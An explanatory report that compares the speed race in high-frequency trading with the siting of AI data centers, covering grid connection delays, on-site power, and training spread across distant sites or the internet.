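Defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and trading easier, as Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*. A market maker who can change a quote quickly takes less risk in posting it and can offer a better price. Firms that trade between markets also keep prices consistent across them. Respectable evidence supports this view. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites a 2014 study by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, who found that fast traders tend to buy and sell in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. It also cites Carrion, who found in 2013 that prices absorb news about the whole market sooner on days with more high-frequency trading.

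Trading has also become much cheaper since computers replaced people, but Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in cost came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. The timing matters because critics of latency arbitrage object to paying for the difference in speed between one fast computer and another, not to fast computers themselves. In the London data, even the fastest firms lost money on the quotes that others hit in races and made a modest profit on the rest.

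Rain between Chicago and New Jersey sometimes knocks out the microwave networks, leaving the fastest firms to use fiber like everybody else. In *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020), Shkilko and Sokolov compared trading during these outages with trading at other times and found that it was cheaper when the networks were down. Costs should have risen if the fastest links were mainly helping market makers offer better prices.

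### Changing first come, first served

Exchanges took their rule about time from the trading floor, where the first broker to call out a price had the first claim on a trade. People can't tell who spoke first to within a microsecond, so speed beyond a certain point was useless there. Computers can, so the same rule came to reward traders for being microseconds faster, which its users had never intended.

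Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and treat them all as having arrived at the same time. It would then execute every trade at the single price at which the most shares can change hands.

In the SPY example, the market maker would then normally have until the end of the interval to withdraw the old offer. If it failed to, the snipers would still not get their bargain, because several of them would bid against each other for the same 1,000 shares, up to the full value of $130.02 a share. Being faster would help only if the news came so late in the interval that one firm could act on it before the deadline and another couldn't. With a tenth-of-a-second interval, a 10-microsecond advantage would matter one time in 10,000, and even the 2.6 milliseconds that separate microwave from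 Spread's cable would matter only about 3% of the time. The designers also told the US futures regulator that batching would give computers time to keep up in a rush, making sudden crashes less likely.

A speed bump, or deliberate delay, changes less. IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming messages by 350 microseconds by sending them through a coil of fiber about 60 kilometers long. The coil delays cancellations too, so it doesn't change who wins a race for an ordinary quote. It does protect orders whose prices IEX adjusts automatically, because IEX can update them while the snipers' messages are still in the coil. Between 2015 and 2019, the Chicago Stock Exchange, one of Cboe's exchanges and ICE Futures proposed delays, under names such as "Liquidity Provider Protection", that would slow only the orders that hit a quote and let its owner cancel without delay. This deals with sniping directly,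 but it also gives market makers time to back out when an ordinary investor tries to accept their price.

An investor who splits a large order between New York and Chicago can't make both halves arrive together, so a fast trader who notices one half can reach the other market before the second. Kuhle would let investors specify when an exchange should execute each order, rather than slow anyone down. In the paper's example of an investor in Albany, New York, 96% of split orders are exposed to such traders under present rules. If the investor set both halves to execute 150 milliseconds after sending, over 99% would do so simultaneously. Exchanges' clocks are accurate enough for this. The remedy covers only price gaps caused by split orders, so it wouldn't help a market maker whose quotes public news had made out of date, or a trader who wanted to buy only in Chicago.

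Angel doubted that slowing the race would do more good than harm, but considered the question open. Angel sat on the boards of two stock exchanges, Direct Edge's EDGA and EDGX, but the warning against simply banning co-location is hard to fault. As long as the first message wins, firms would move to the nearest available building and pay rent to its landlord instead of the exchange. Direct Edge itself sold no co-location, and firms rented space in the same commercial data centers.

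Batch auctions would weaken firms' reason to locate next to the matching engine. A firm 1,000 kilometers away could compete on nearly equal terms in most auctions, and much of the market for cross-connects, rooftop antennas and microwave towers would disappear. The matching engine would probably stay where it was, because traders are drawn to a market with many buyers and sellers regardless of speed. The first-come rule explains why firms crowd into the building and pay for links between buildings, but not why those buildings are in New Jersey or London.

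Exchanges have little reason to end the speed race. Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, conclude that competition keeps US exchanges' trading fees low, but that the exchanges still earn good money from selling speed, mainly through co-location and their own data feeds. An exchange that ended the race would make those products much less valuable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, partly blames the SEC. A US exchange needs the SEC's approval to switch to batch auctions, which takes time and money. Once one exchange had won approval, its rivals could follow without bearing the same cost.

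## Where is AI computing located, and what decides the site?

Trading firms crowd into a few buildings to be near the exchange's matching engine. AI companies don't need to be near any such machine, so they can put the chips that train models and answer users' questions almost anywhere with enough electricity. Yet nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in one country.

### Country, owner and building

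The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, compared with 14% for China and less than 5% for the European Union, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). All the major AI data centers known in Europe together appear to hold less compute than a single Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

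Shares like these come from incomplete lists of known clusters. The list behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little is public about China's data centers. But a different method gives nearly the same US share. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Smuggling makes the Chinese share less certain than the US share.

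The American lead is older than the AI boom and will probably last for some years. The United States has 5,427 data centers of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At the end of September 2025, it also had 15.9 GW of the 23.1 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide, according to *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026). The sites under construction in the Americas averaged about 55 MW, compared with about 11 MW in Asia and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

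Ownership is about as concentrated as location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data center networks. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of those came from chips Google designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The 71% is close to the 72% for location only by coincidence, since hyperscalers often build abroad and many other companies own chips in the United States.

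OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half between them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest goes to systems that choose advertisements and videos, and to smaller companies' models. Use may soon become more concentrated, because OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world total was tripling. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the total between them and that share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% in two and a half years.

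No single data center has a share close to these. In late December 2025, the largest AI data center was New Carlisle, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by then, and perhaps 16 million were running, so New Carlisle held 2% to 3% of the total. The world's stock tripled during 2025. If it has kept growing at that rate, it reached about 55 million in late November 2026, and Colossus 2, with nearly 1.5 million, held a little under 3%.

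Outside the very largest sites, AI compute is spread across many places. In September 2026, Epoch AI counted 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute, and by early December it counted 99 sites with 46%. The estimate is rough, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of 30% to 79%, and the count leaves out many sites below 100 MW. If the 46% figure is right, the average site on the list holds less than half a percent of the world's AI compute.

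The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Compute has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt, and the two rates imply that compute per megawatt has risen by about 40% a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, sales of new AI compute worldwide double every nine months, so the largest site has been growing slightly faster than the industry. The largest site's share of AI compute worldwide was about 1.5% a year before New Carlisle's 2% to 3%.

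Since August 2024, the record has also moved among six sites in Nebraska, Tennessee, Indiana, Georgia and Ohio, some of which have held it more than once, according to Epoch AI's list. In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the next holders would be in Texas, Iowa and Louisiana. The main US stock exchanges, by contrast, have kept their matching engines in the same three New Jersey towns over the same period. AI computing is much more concentrated by country and owner than by building, and companies put up the largest buildings wherever they can find power.

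### What a year's delay costs

To learn why companies build where they do, Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the same 100 MW data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. A data center that size is large but no longer big enough to train the leading models.

The model estimates a project's value over its life by subtracting its costs from twelve years of income from renting out the chips. The upfront costs are chips, buildings, electrical systems, liquid cooling and on-site generators. After that come yearly bills for electricity, maintenance and staff, and each country's taxes. The study assumes that an Nvidia GB200, a unit that combines two AI chips with an ordinary processor, rents for $10 an hour at first and for less as newer chips appear. It also assumes that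 customers use 70% of the capacity and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. It discounts later income and costs by 6% a year, because a large technology company pays about that much for capital. The estimated value is roughly $10 billion for an American site.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time to see how much of that value disappeared.

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Value lost |
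|---|---|
| Opening one year late | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Electricity prices rise by half | $221 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Federal tax rule on equipment becomes less generous | $61 million |
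| Hot climate instead of Finland's | $60 million |

A year's delay costs 5.5% of the project's value, more than any other change in the table. A developer should therefore be willing to pay twice the usual price for electricity to open a year earlier. A Wall Street analyst told the researchers that "power rules everything right now", whatever its price.

Most of the $550 million follows from the 6% rate. If every cost and every receipt came a year later, a $10 billion project would lose

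$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) ≈ $570 million

which is close to the model's result. The rate suits a hyperscaler that can pay for a data center out of its own profits. A smaller company that had to pay 12% for its capital would lose nearly 11% of the project's value in a year.

These calculations also leave out the reason that probably matters most to an AI company. A developer that gets its chips running first can train a better model, win customers with it, and use it to help build the next one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe this advantage, but the cost model doesn't include it, so delay probably costs a company like OpenAI more than the table suggests. Idle money matters less than one might expect, because chips are about two-thirds of the cost of a data center and usually arrive last. A stalled project therefore ties up mainly land, buildings and labor.

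The table can mislead because the researchers chose the size of each change. A doubling of electricity prices and a year's delay are not equally likely, and the choice of country depends on how much each factor actually varies between countries. Chips cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor make little difference. India has much lower construction costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

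Income from customers matters more than any of these factors. Earning 5% more from them would raise the site's value by about 8.5%, more than a year's delay would reduce it. The model assumes the same income in every country, so it can't show whether customers would pay more for compute in one place than in another.

### How long a data center takes to build

Time to power is the time from a project's approval to chips running on electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate it at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries in their estimates take between two and three years. The 18-month difference between the United States and Germany would be worth about $800 million on a 100 MW site at the model's rate.

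Much of the difference is due to how governments and utilities handle requests. The UAE can order its state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. In Finland, officials process several permits at once, and wind farms have given the country surplus electricity. Germany has one of the most congested grids in Europe, and some developers have reportedly gone to Belgium instead. A major South Korean transmission line due in 2019 is eight years behind schedule.

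Differences between American states are as large as those between countries, and the national average of 24 months describes places like Texas better than it describes California. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first chips were running 13 to 16 months after work began. Amazon had nearly 500 MW in operation at New Carlisle within 18 months. These are among the fastest projects anywhere. Across the big sites being tracked in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

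The estimates are less certain than their precision suggests. For the United States, the researchers started with 20 projects from Epoch AI's list. Projects with their own power plants took 13 months on average, and those that relied on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects and because queues have lengthened since, then used the midpoint, 24 months. For the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. They have moderate to low confidence in their estimates for every country except the United States. None of the figures includes the time spent finding land or getting the first planning permits, which can take years but is seldom publicly recorded.

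The country ranking is also fragile. The UAE comes first and the United States second, but a one-year delay would push the United States down to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would move up to second. The war with Iran is a separate problem for Gulf sites, and the main ranking leaves it out.

Speed doesn't fully explain the UAE's first place either. Its advantage over the United States is 3.5% of the project's value, but a two-month head start is worth only about 1% in the model. The rest probably comes from tax. The model provides good evidence that delay is expensive, but weaker evidence that speed alone decides which country wins.

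### Waiting for the grid

One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and few grids have that much to spare in one place. Before connecting a data center that needs a gigawatt, a utility must check whether its existing lines and substations could carry the load on the busiest day of the year. If they couldn't, someone has to build new ones. Meanwhile, the developer waits behind earlier applicants, including companies that have applied in several places but will build in only one. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers drop two-thirds of data centers' requests when they have to pay.

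New power plants also have to wait to connect to the grid, which delays the supply that data centers need. In the United States, connecting a new power source took an average of five years in 2023, up from less than two between 2000 and 2007. Wind and solar farms are smaller and more numerous than the coal and gas plants that the process was designed for, so grid operators have far more applications to study. In 2024, the median project above 20 MW took 30 months to get approval and another 35 to start operating.

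Electrical equipment is scarce as well. Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage so machines can use it. Large transformers are custom-made, usually abroad, by workers who are hard to find. The average wait for one in North America has grown from one year before the pandemic to more than two, and some buyers wait five. The United States also built only about 700 miles of long-distance power lines a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

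Most grid operators make a new power plant wait to connect until they have strengthened the network enough to carry its full output at peak times. The Texas operator, ERCOT, shortens the wait by letting the plant connect first and telling it to produce less when the lines are full. Projects there connect in two to three years, compared with five to seven in most of the country. Epoch AI's list has 15 AI sites in Texas, more than twice as many as in any other state. Faster grid connection is probably part of the reason, though Texas also has plenty of gas and open land, and officials who welcome large projects.

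Ohio and Virginia come next, with seven sites each. Both are served by PJM, the largest American grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. The price for the year beginning in June 2026 was the maximum its rules allowed, about eleven times the price two years earlier. Rapid growth in data centers was one of the main causes of the increase, and households pay part of the cost.

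The shortage is unlikely to end soon because demand is so large. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list can draw about 20 GW, including cooling, and almost all of that has been added since 2024. The United States added only about 50 GW of generating capacity from 2000 to 2023, after adjusting for the hours when wind and solar produce little. AI data centers worldwide will probably need more than 100 GW by 2030.

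Part of this demand could fit on the existing grid if data centers used less power when demand peaks. Grids have to meet the highest peak of the year, so they have unused capacity at most other times. The IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could take on another 110 GW of data centers if the centers could cut their use for 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. During those hours, operators could run on batteries, postpone some work or move it to another region. Training runs are easier to pause than services such as hospital records.

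### Power plants in the parking lot

Many developers now generate their own electricity while they wait for a grid connection. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because it never passes through the utility's meter. It usually comes from gas turbines or large piston engines beside the data center. SpaceXAI has about 460 MW of turbines at Colossus in Memphis, and OpenAI's Abilene site uses turbines to power part of its first phase. Developers expect to have some on-site power at around 30% of planned American data centers.

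Getting the equipment takes one to two years, but a site can still start operating a year or more before the grid connection arrives. Companies accept the expense because a delay would cost more. In the model, doubling the price of the turbines would lower the value of a 100 MW site by $168 million, less than a third of the loss from a year's delay.

Turbines have become hard to buy as more developers turn to them to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Large turbines, of about 50 MW or more, now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold all it can make through 2028. Small turbines arrive sooner, but their supply is tightening too.

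On-site power also usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power. When a plant breaks down, a grid can draw on hundreds of others, but a data center without a grid connection has to buy spare turbines and batteries. That is manageable at a few hundred megawatts but much harder at several gigawatts, a scale few contractors have any experience with.

Pollution is another problem. Google is building a gas plant for a Texas data center that could emit more carbon dioxide in a year than the city of San Francisco. In Memphis, xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, which helps explain why Colossus 1 opened so quickly and why other developers may not be able to copy it. Solar panels with batteries avoid most of these problems but need a lot of land, and one solar developer told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permits were the worst bottleneck.

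Most operators therefore plan to use on-site gas for a few years and then switch to the grid. Epoch AI expects almost every site to connect eventually, and treats a substation in satellite images as one sign of an AI data center. Gas lets developers open before the grid connection is ready, but they still tend to choose places where one will come.

### Why the cloud grew up in Northern Virginia

The world's largest group of data centers is around Ashburn, Virginia, about 50 kilometers from Washington, and most of it has little to do with AI. It grew for reasons closer to those behind London's currency market. In the early 1990s, internet companies began exchanging traffic at MAE-East, one of the first large connection points, in Washington's Virginia suburbs. Each company that joins a connection point makes it more useful, because one cable into the building reaches all the others. AOL, then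 the biggest seller of internet access in the United States, moved its headquarters nearby. In the late 1990s, Equinix opened a data center in Ashburn where networks could connect directly to each other, and in 2006 Amazon opened its first group of cloud data centers in the area. Land and electricity were cheap, and Virginia later exempted data center equipment from sales tax.

Ordinary cloud computing also needs data centers to be close together. When a customer moves money between accounts, a bank's software may save the change in two buildings before confirming it, in case one of them fails. A signal takes half a millisecond to go there and back through fiber if the buildings are 50 kilometers apart, and 40 milliseconds if they are 4,000 kilometers apart. A program that has to save twenty changes one after another would wait 10 milliseconds in the first case and 800 in the second. Cloud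 companies therefore build data centers in groups, close enough together to keep copies of the same data. Customers whose programs use one another's data have a reason to choose the same group.

This history gave Virginia a large share of the world's data and the fiber to move it, which matters to a business that wants an AI model to work on records it already keeps there. It matters much less for training, because a developer only has to copy its training data to a new site once. Finding a gigawatt of power is much more important, and none of the five largest AI sites is in Virginia. In 2022, the local utility, Dominion Energy, warned that it would take years to supply all the data centers planned for part of the Ashburn area because it didn't have enough transmission lines.

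### Which users need a data center nearby

Training has no users waiting for an answer, and for most inference, network delay is too small a part of the wait to notice, even over long distances. A round trip between London and a data center in Texas takes roughly 80 milliseconds over a direct fiber route, and somewhat more over a real one.

Network delays could add up when an AI system works as an agent, taking many steps and fetching information between them. A hundred exchanges between London and Texas would add eight seconds, but a task with a hundred steps often takes many minutes or hours. The developer can also usually avoid the delay by keeping the agent's tools in the same data center as the model.

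Prices also suggest that customers don't care a great deal about having chips nearby. If they did, they would probably pay much more for them in countries with few AI data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Amazon and Google charged in January 2026 for the same generation of Nvidia chips. Prices in most of the countries in their model were within 10% of one another. South Korea was the exception, at 23% more.

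Some uses of AI need computing nearby. People expect a reply in conversation within about 200 milliseconds, so a network round trip of 80 milliseconds takes up a large part of the time available for live translation or a spoken conversation with an AI system. A car at 100 kilometers an hour travels more than two meters in that time. Industrial robots and live video analysis for soldiers have similar limits. Engineers put small models on chips inside the car or robot when they can, but a model that needs more memory than those chips have must run in a data center.

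The distances are much greater than in trading. Suppose a robot needs an answer within 20 milliseconds and the model takes 10 to produce it. That leaves 10 milliseconds for the signal's round trip, so the data center can be up to 1,000 kilometers away by fiber. Even if real routes and equipment use up half of that time, a site 500 kilometers away will do. Unlike a trading firm, the robot gains nothing from getting an answer before its deadline.

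If AI uses that need fast responses grow, they will spread inference over more regions. Privacy laws and rules on where a country's data may go have a similar effect, because they require some customers to use a data center in their own country, however fast the connection to one abroad. Cloud companies have spent two decades building data centers around the world for both reasons. Neither reason applies to the very largest sites, because they are mainly used for training.

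## Can AI training be spread across distant sites?

A company that can't find a gigawatt of power in one place could train a single model across several smaller sites, if chips hundreds of kilometers apart didn't spend too much time waiting for one another's results.

There are two different ways to try this. In multi-site training, one company joins several large data centers with dedicated fiber. In internet training, many people or firms each contribute a few chips over ordinary internet connections. The methods overlap, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that people in policy debates often confuse the two.

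### Why the chips have to exchange data

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, and work out how to change every parameter slightly to improve its predictions. These proposed changes are called gradients. The chips apply them and start on the next batch.

A leading model is too big for one chip, so engineers split it across many. Chips that share the arithmetic for one layer must swap partial results many times within a training step, which works only over very fast, short links. Data parallelism instead splits each batch of training text among sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients from its share of the batch. The sites then combine their gradients and all make the same update.

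If site A processes 60% of the batch and site B processes 40%, the combined gradient for each parameter is:

0.6 × (A's gradient) + 0.4 × (B's gradient)

A single site processing the whole batch would have computed the same number, apart from rounding, so data parallelism adds time but doesn't make the model worse. It also needs only one exchange per step, which makes it the natural choice for long distances.

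### Ten gigawatts at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical training run far larger than any attempted so far. It would use 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. One in Maryland generates only 2% of its potential annual output. A data center next to each plant would give 10 GW in total, and a 4,800-kilometer loop of fiber would connect the data centers. These particular plants probably couldn't spare that much, but they show that the grid has a lot of unused power in areas where no single site could supply 10 GW.

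The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. At a typical 30% of their theoretical speed, the chips would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is a hundred times the computation used to train Grok 4, an xAI model whose training run was the largest at the time.

How often the sites must synchronize depends on the size of the batch. A bigger batch gives more accurate gradients, but beyond a certain point extra text adds very little. For a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), Epoch AI puts that point at about 1.1 billion tokens:

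2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the gradients come to 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits), and each link in the loop has to carry about that much at every step. Suppose the links run at 6 petabits a second (Pbps):

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 Pbps ≈ 0.19 seconds to send the data

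4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km ≈ 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel

The total is about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of the step. At worst, the run would take five days longer than on a single site. The real delay should be smaller, because gradients for some layers are ready before others and the sites can start sending them while the chips are still computing.

Laying the fiber would cost about $290 million, nearly all of it for underground installation rather than the glass itself. Switches at the 23 sites would add $120 million. The total of $410 million is under 1% of the roughly $90 billion that the data centers would cost to build, excluding about $150 billion for the chips.

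Nobody has built links this fast, however. At 6 Pbps, each would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a new 57.6 Tbps link between two data centers 300 kilometers apart as one of the highest-capacity dedicated connections for AI research, but a 6 Pbps link would be about a hundred times faster. A company could reach 6 Pbps without new technology by laying more strands of the same fiber, but the job would be large and involve permits in many states.

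The batch size is a weaker assumption, because it extrapolates from much smaller experiments. If the largest useful batch were only a tenth as big, the sites would have to synchronize about every half second. The signal's travel time alone would then take up 5% of each step. The links would also have to be ten times faster, which is more than the equipment at the smallest site could handle. The 10 GW run looks feasible, but large enough errors in the assumptions could change that.

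### The cost of a delay in trading and in training

A 24-millisecond delay would make a trading firm too slow to compete. In the 10 GW training run, the same delay at each of 1.8 million steps would total 12 hours over 100 days.

| Delay | Effect on a firm racing for an out-of-date price | Time added to the 100-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds (about the typical winning margin in London) | Loses a typical race | 18 seconds |
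| 2.6 milliseconds (the gap between the best microwave network and Spread Networks' cable) | Loses nearly every race between Chicago and New Jersey | About 80 minutes |
| 24 milliseconds | Has no chance | 12 hours |

The right-hand column assumes that the chips sit idle during the delay, so it overstates the loss.

Signal delay matters less in AI training than in electronic trading, partly because a training step takes seconds. Finishing late also matters less, since a developer whose run ends 12 hours late still has the model, whereas a trader who comes second gets nothing. Epoch AI notes that hollow-core fiber, which trading firms already use, would speed up the signals. Over 4,800 kilometers it would save about four hours in 100 days of training, and no AI company has much reason to pay for that.

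A test by Nvidia supports the calculation. The company trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then repeated the run with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The split run achieved more than 96% of the speed of the single-site run. Nvidia sells the networking equipment, so it has an interest in the result, and 3,072 chips is a small fraction of a leading cluster, but the test leaves little doubt that a training run can be split across that distance.

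### How companies link their sites

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranged the work for Llama 4. Chips that shared a layer stayed within one zone of a building, where the network was fastest. Different zones handled successive groups of layers and passed their results along. Data parallelism ran between the buildings, and only 11.3% of the traffic crossed between them. Nearly all messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, so the buildings were probably no more than 10 to 20 kilometers apart.

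Meta expects to need millions of chips for future models and says that power and grid limits are forcing it to spread training across regions that may be more than 200 kilometers apart. Its engineers tested clusters joined by spools of fiber up to 500 kilometers long. Long links are workable, but a poor division of the work slows training. In tests and simulations, the best arrangement for a given network made training up to 65% faster than Meta's existing setup.

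Other companies have published less. Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, according to Kryś and colleagues, but neither has said how far apart they were. Microsoft is connecting its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses with a dedicated AI network and laid about 120,000 miles of new fiber in a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. The industry usually counts every strand in a cable separately, and by that count the 10 GW loop would need about 700,000 miles of fiber.

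Companies still build the biggest campuses they can. Long links add points of failure and make it harder to schedule work and recover from errors. Each extra site also means more permits to get and more skilled workers to find locally. Epoch AI also argues that a single campus is safer because it can run any training method that works across distant sites, as well as future methods that need constant communication. It expects companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to link several once a run needs more than 10 GW. If so, companies would spread training across sites mainly to get around grid limits.

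Europe has a stronger reason to spread training across sites sooner, because no European country has a site close to the size of the American ones. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, proposes joining the continent's data centers for training. It counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Both figures must leave out a lot, since Epoch AI's estimates imply more than 10 million in the United States alone, but the ratio of about 11 to 1 is plausible.

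Pooling would let the existing chips work on a single large model, but it wouldn't add any chips. If all 123,000 ran at 30% of their theoretical speed for 100 days, they would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is in the range used to train recent leading models. But the chips have other users, and Colossus 2 alone has twelve times as many chips.

The RAND proposal would help more with power and politics. Utilities commit more readily to several modest sites than to one enormous one, and applications can go through several national queues at once. More countries would also get a share of the project. The two researchers recommend mapping spare grid capacity and cross-border fiber, approving a set of sites in advance, and clarifying how data protection law applies when training data crosses a border. Even if all planned capacity is built, they expect Europe to have about 3.2 million H100-equivalents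 in 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million.

### Training over the ordinary internet

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Training DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, over such connections with ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Almost all of that time would be spent sending gradients.

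The main remedy is to synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each participant starts with the same model and trains it alone for many steps on its own share of the text. The participants then compare notes once per round:

participant's change = parameters at the start of the round − parameters at the end

The method averages these changes and treats the average as one large gradient, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. The original experiments allowed up to 500 steps between synchronizations, which cut traffic by up to 500-fold and made the model only slightly worse. The loss in quality occurs because the participants' models drift apart between synchronizations, and averaging them doesn't produce the same model as constant synchronization.

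The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight was like losing a third of the computation, so a run would need about 1.5 times as much to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase cost another factor of 1.5, a run with N participants would need

1.5^(log₈ N)

times as much, or about six times as much for 10,000 participants. That is a rough extrapolation, since the published runs that average whole copies of a model have used far fewer. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, used up to 14.

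Participants can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model, the largest yet trained over the internet. From every block of 4,096 changes to the model, each participant sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest to add to later rounds. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Because participants also synchronized only every 30 steps, total traffic was more than 4,000 times lower than if they had sent full gradients at every step. Each round took 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication.

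Anyone with the right hardware could join, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data center chips, which ruled out hobbyists with gaming computers. A separate program, the validator, checked whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain-based system rewarded the useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with no more than 20 counted in any round.

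Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 32.7% for INTELLECT-1 and 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%, though Covenant-72B was trained on about half as much text. The comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that in early 2026 the best model trained over the internet was about as good as a data center model from three years earlier.

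Pluralis Research has come closer to thousands of people pooling their computers. Its *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. Each contributor held only a few consecutive layers, never a complete copy, and passed the results to the next, so no chip needed enough memory for the whole model. Splitting by layers suits large models because doubling a model's width doubles the data that passes between layers but quadruples the arithmetic within them, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time.

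Large companies are interested in the same methods. In April 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reported that Google had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions on links of only 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

The earlier version of DiLoCo made every site wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a central program merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. This helps most when hardware fails often. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, one fails about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, while training split into eight decoupled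 groups did useful work 88% of the time.

The eight groups also matched ordinary training in tests on models with up to 9 billion parameters, and the gap narrowed as models grew. The 1.5-fold penalty therefore seems too pessimistic for a handful of large sites, but these tests are weak evidence about thousands of small sites or models with trillions of parameters. Meta considers only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because approximations would make its engineers' errors harder to trace.

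### How large could internet training become?

In December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about one-thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, according to Epoch AI. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

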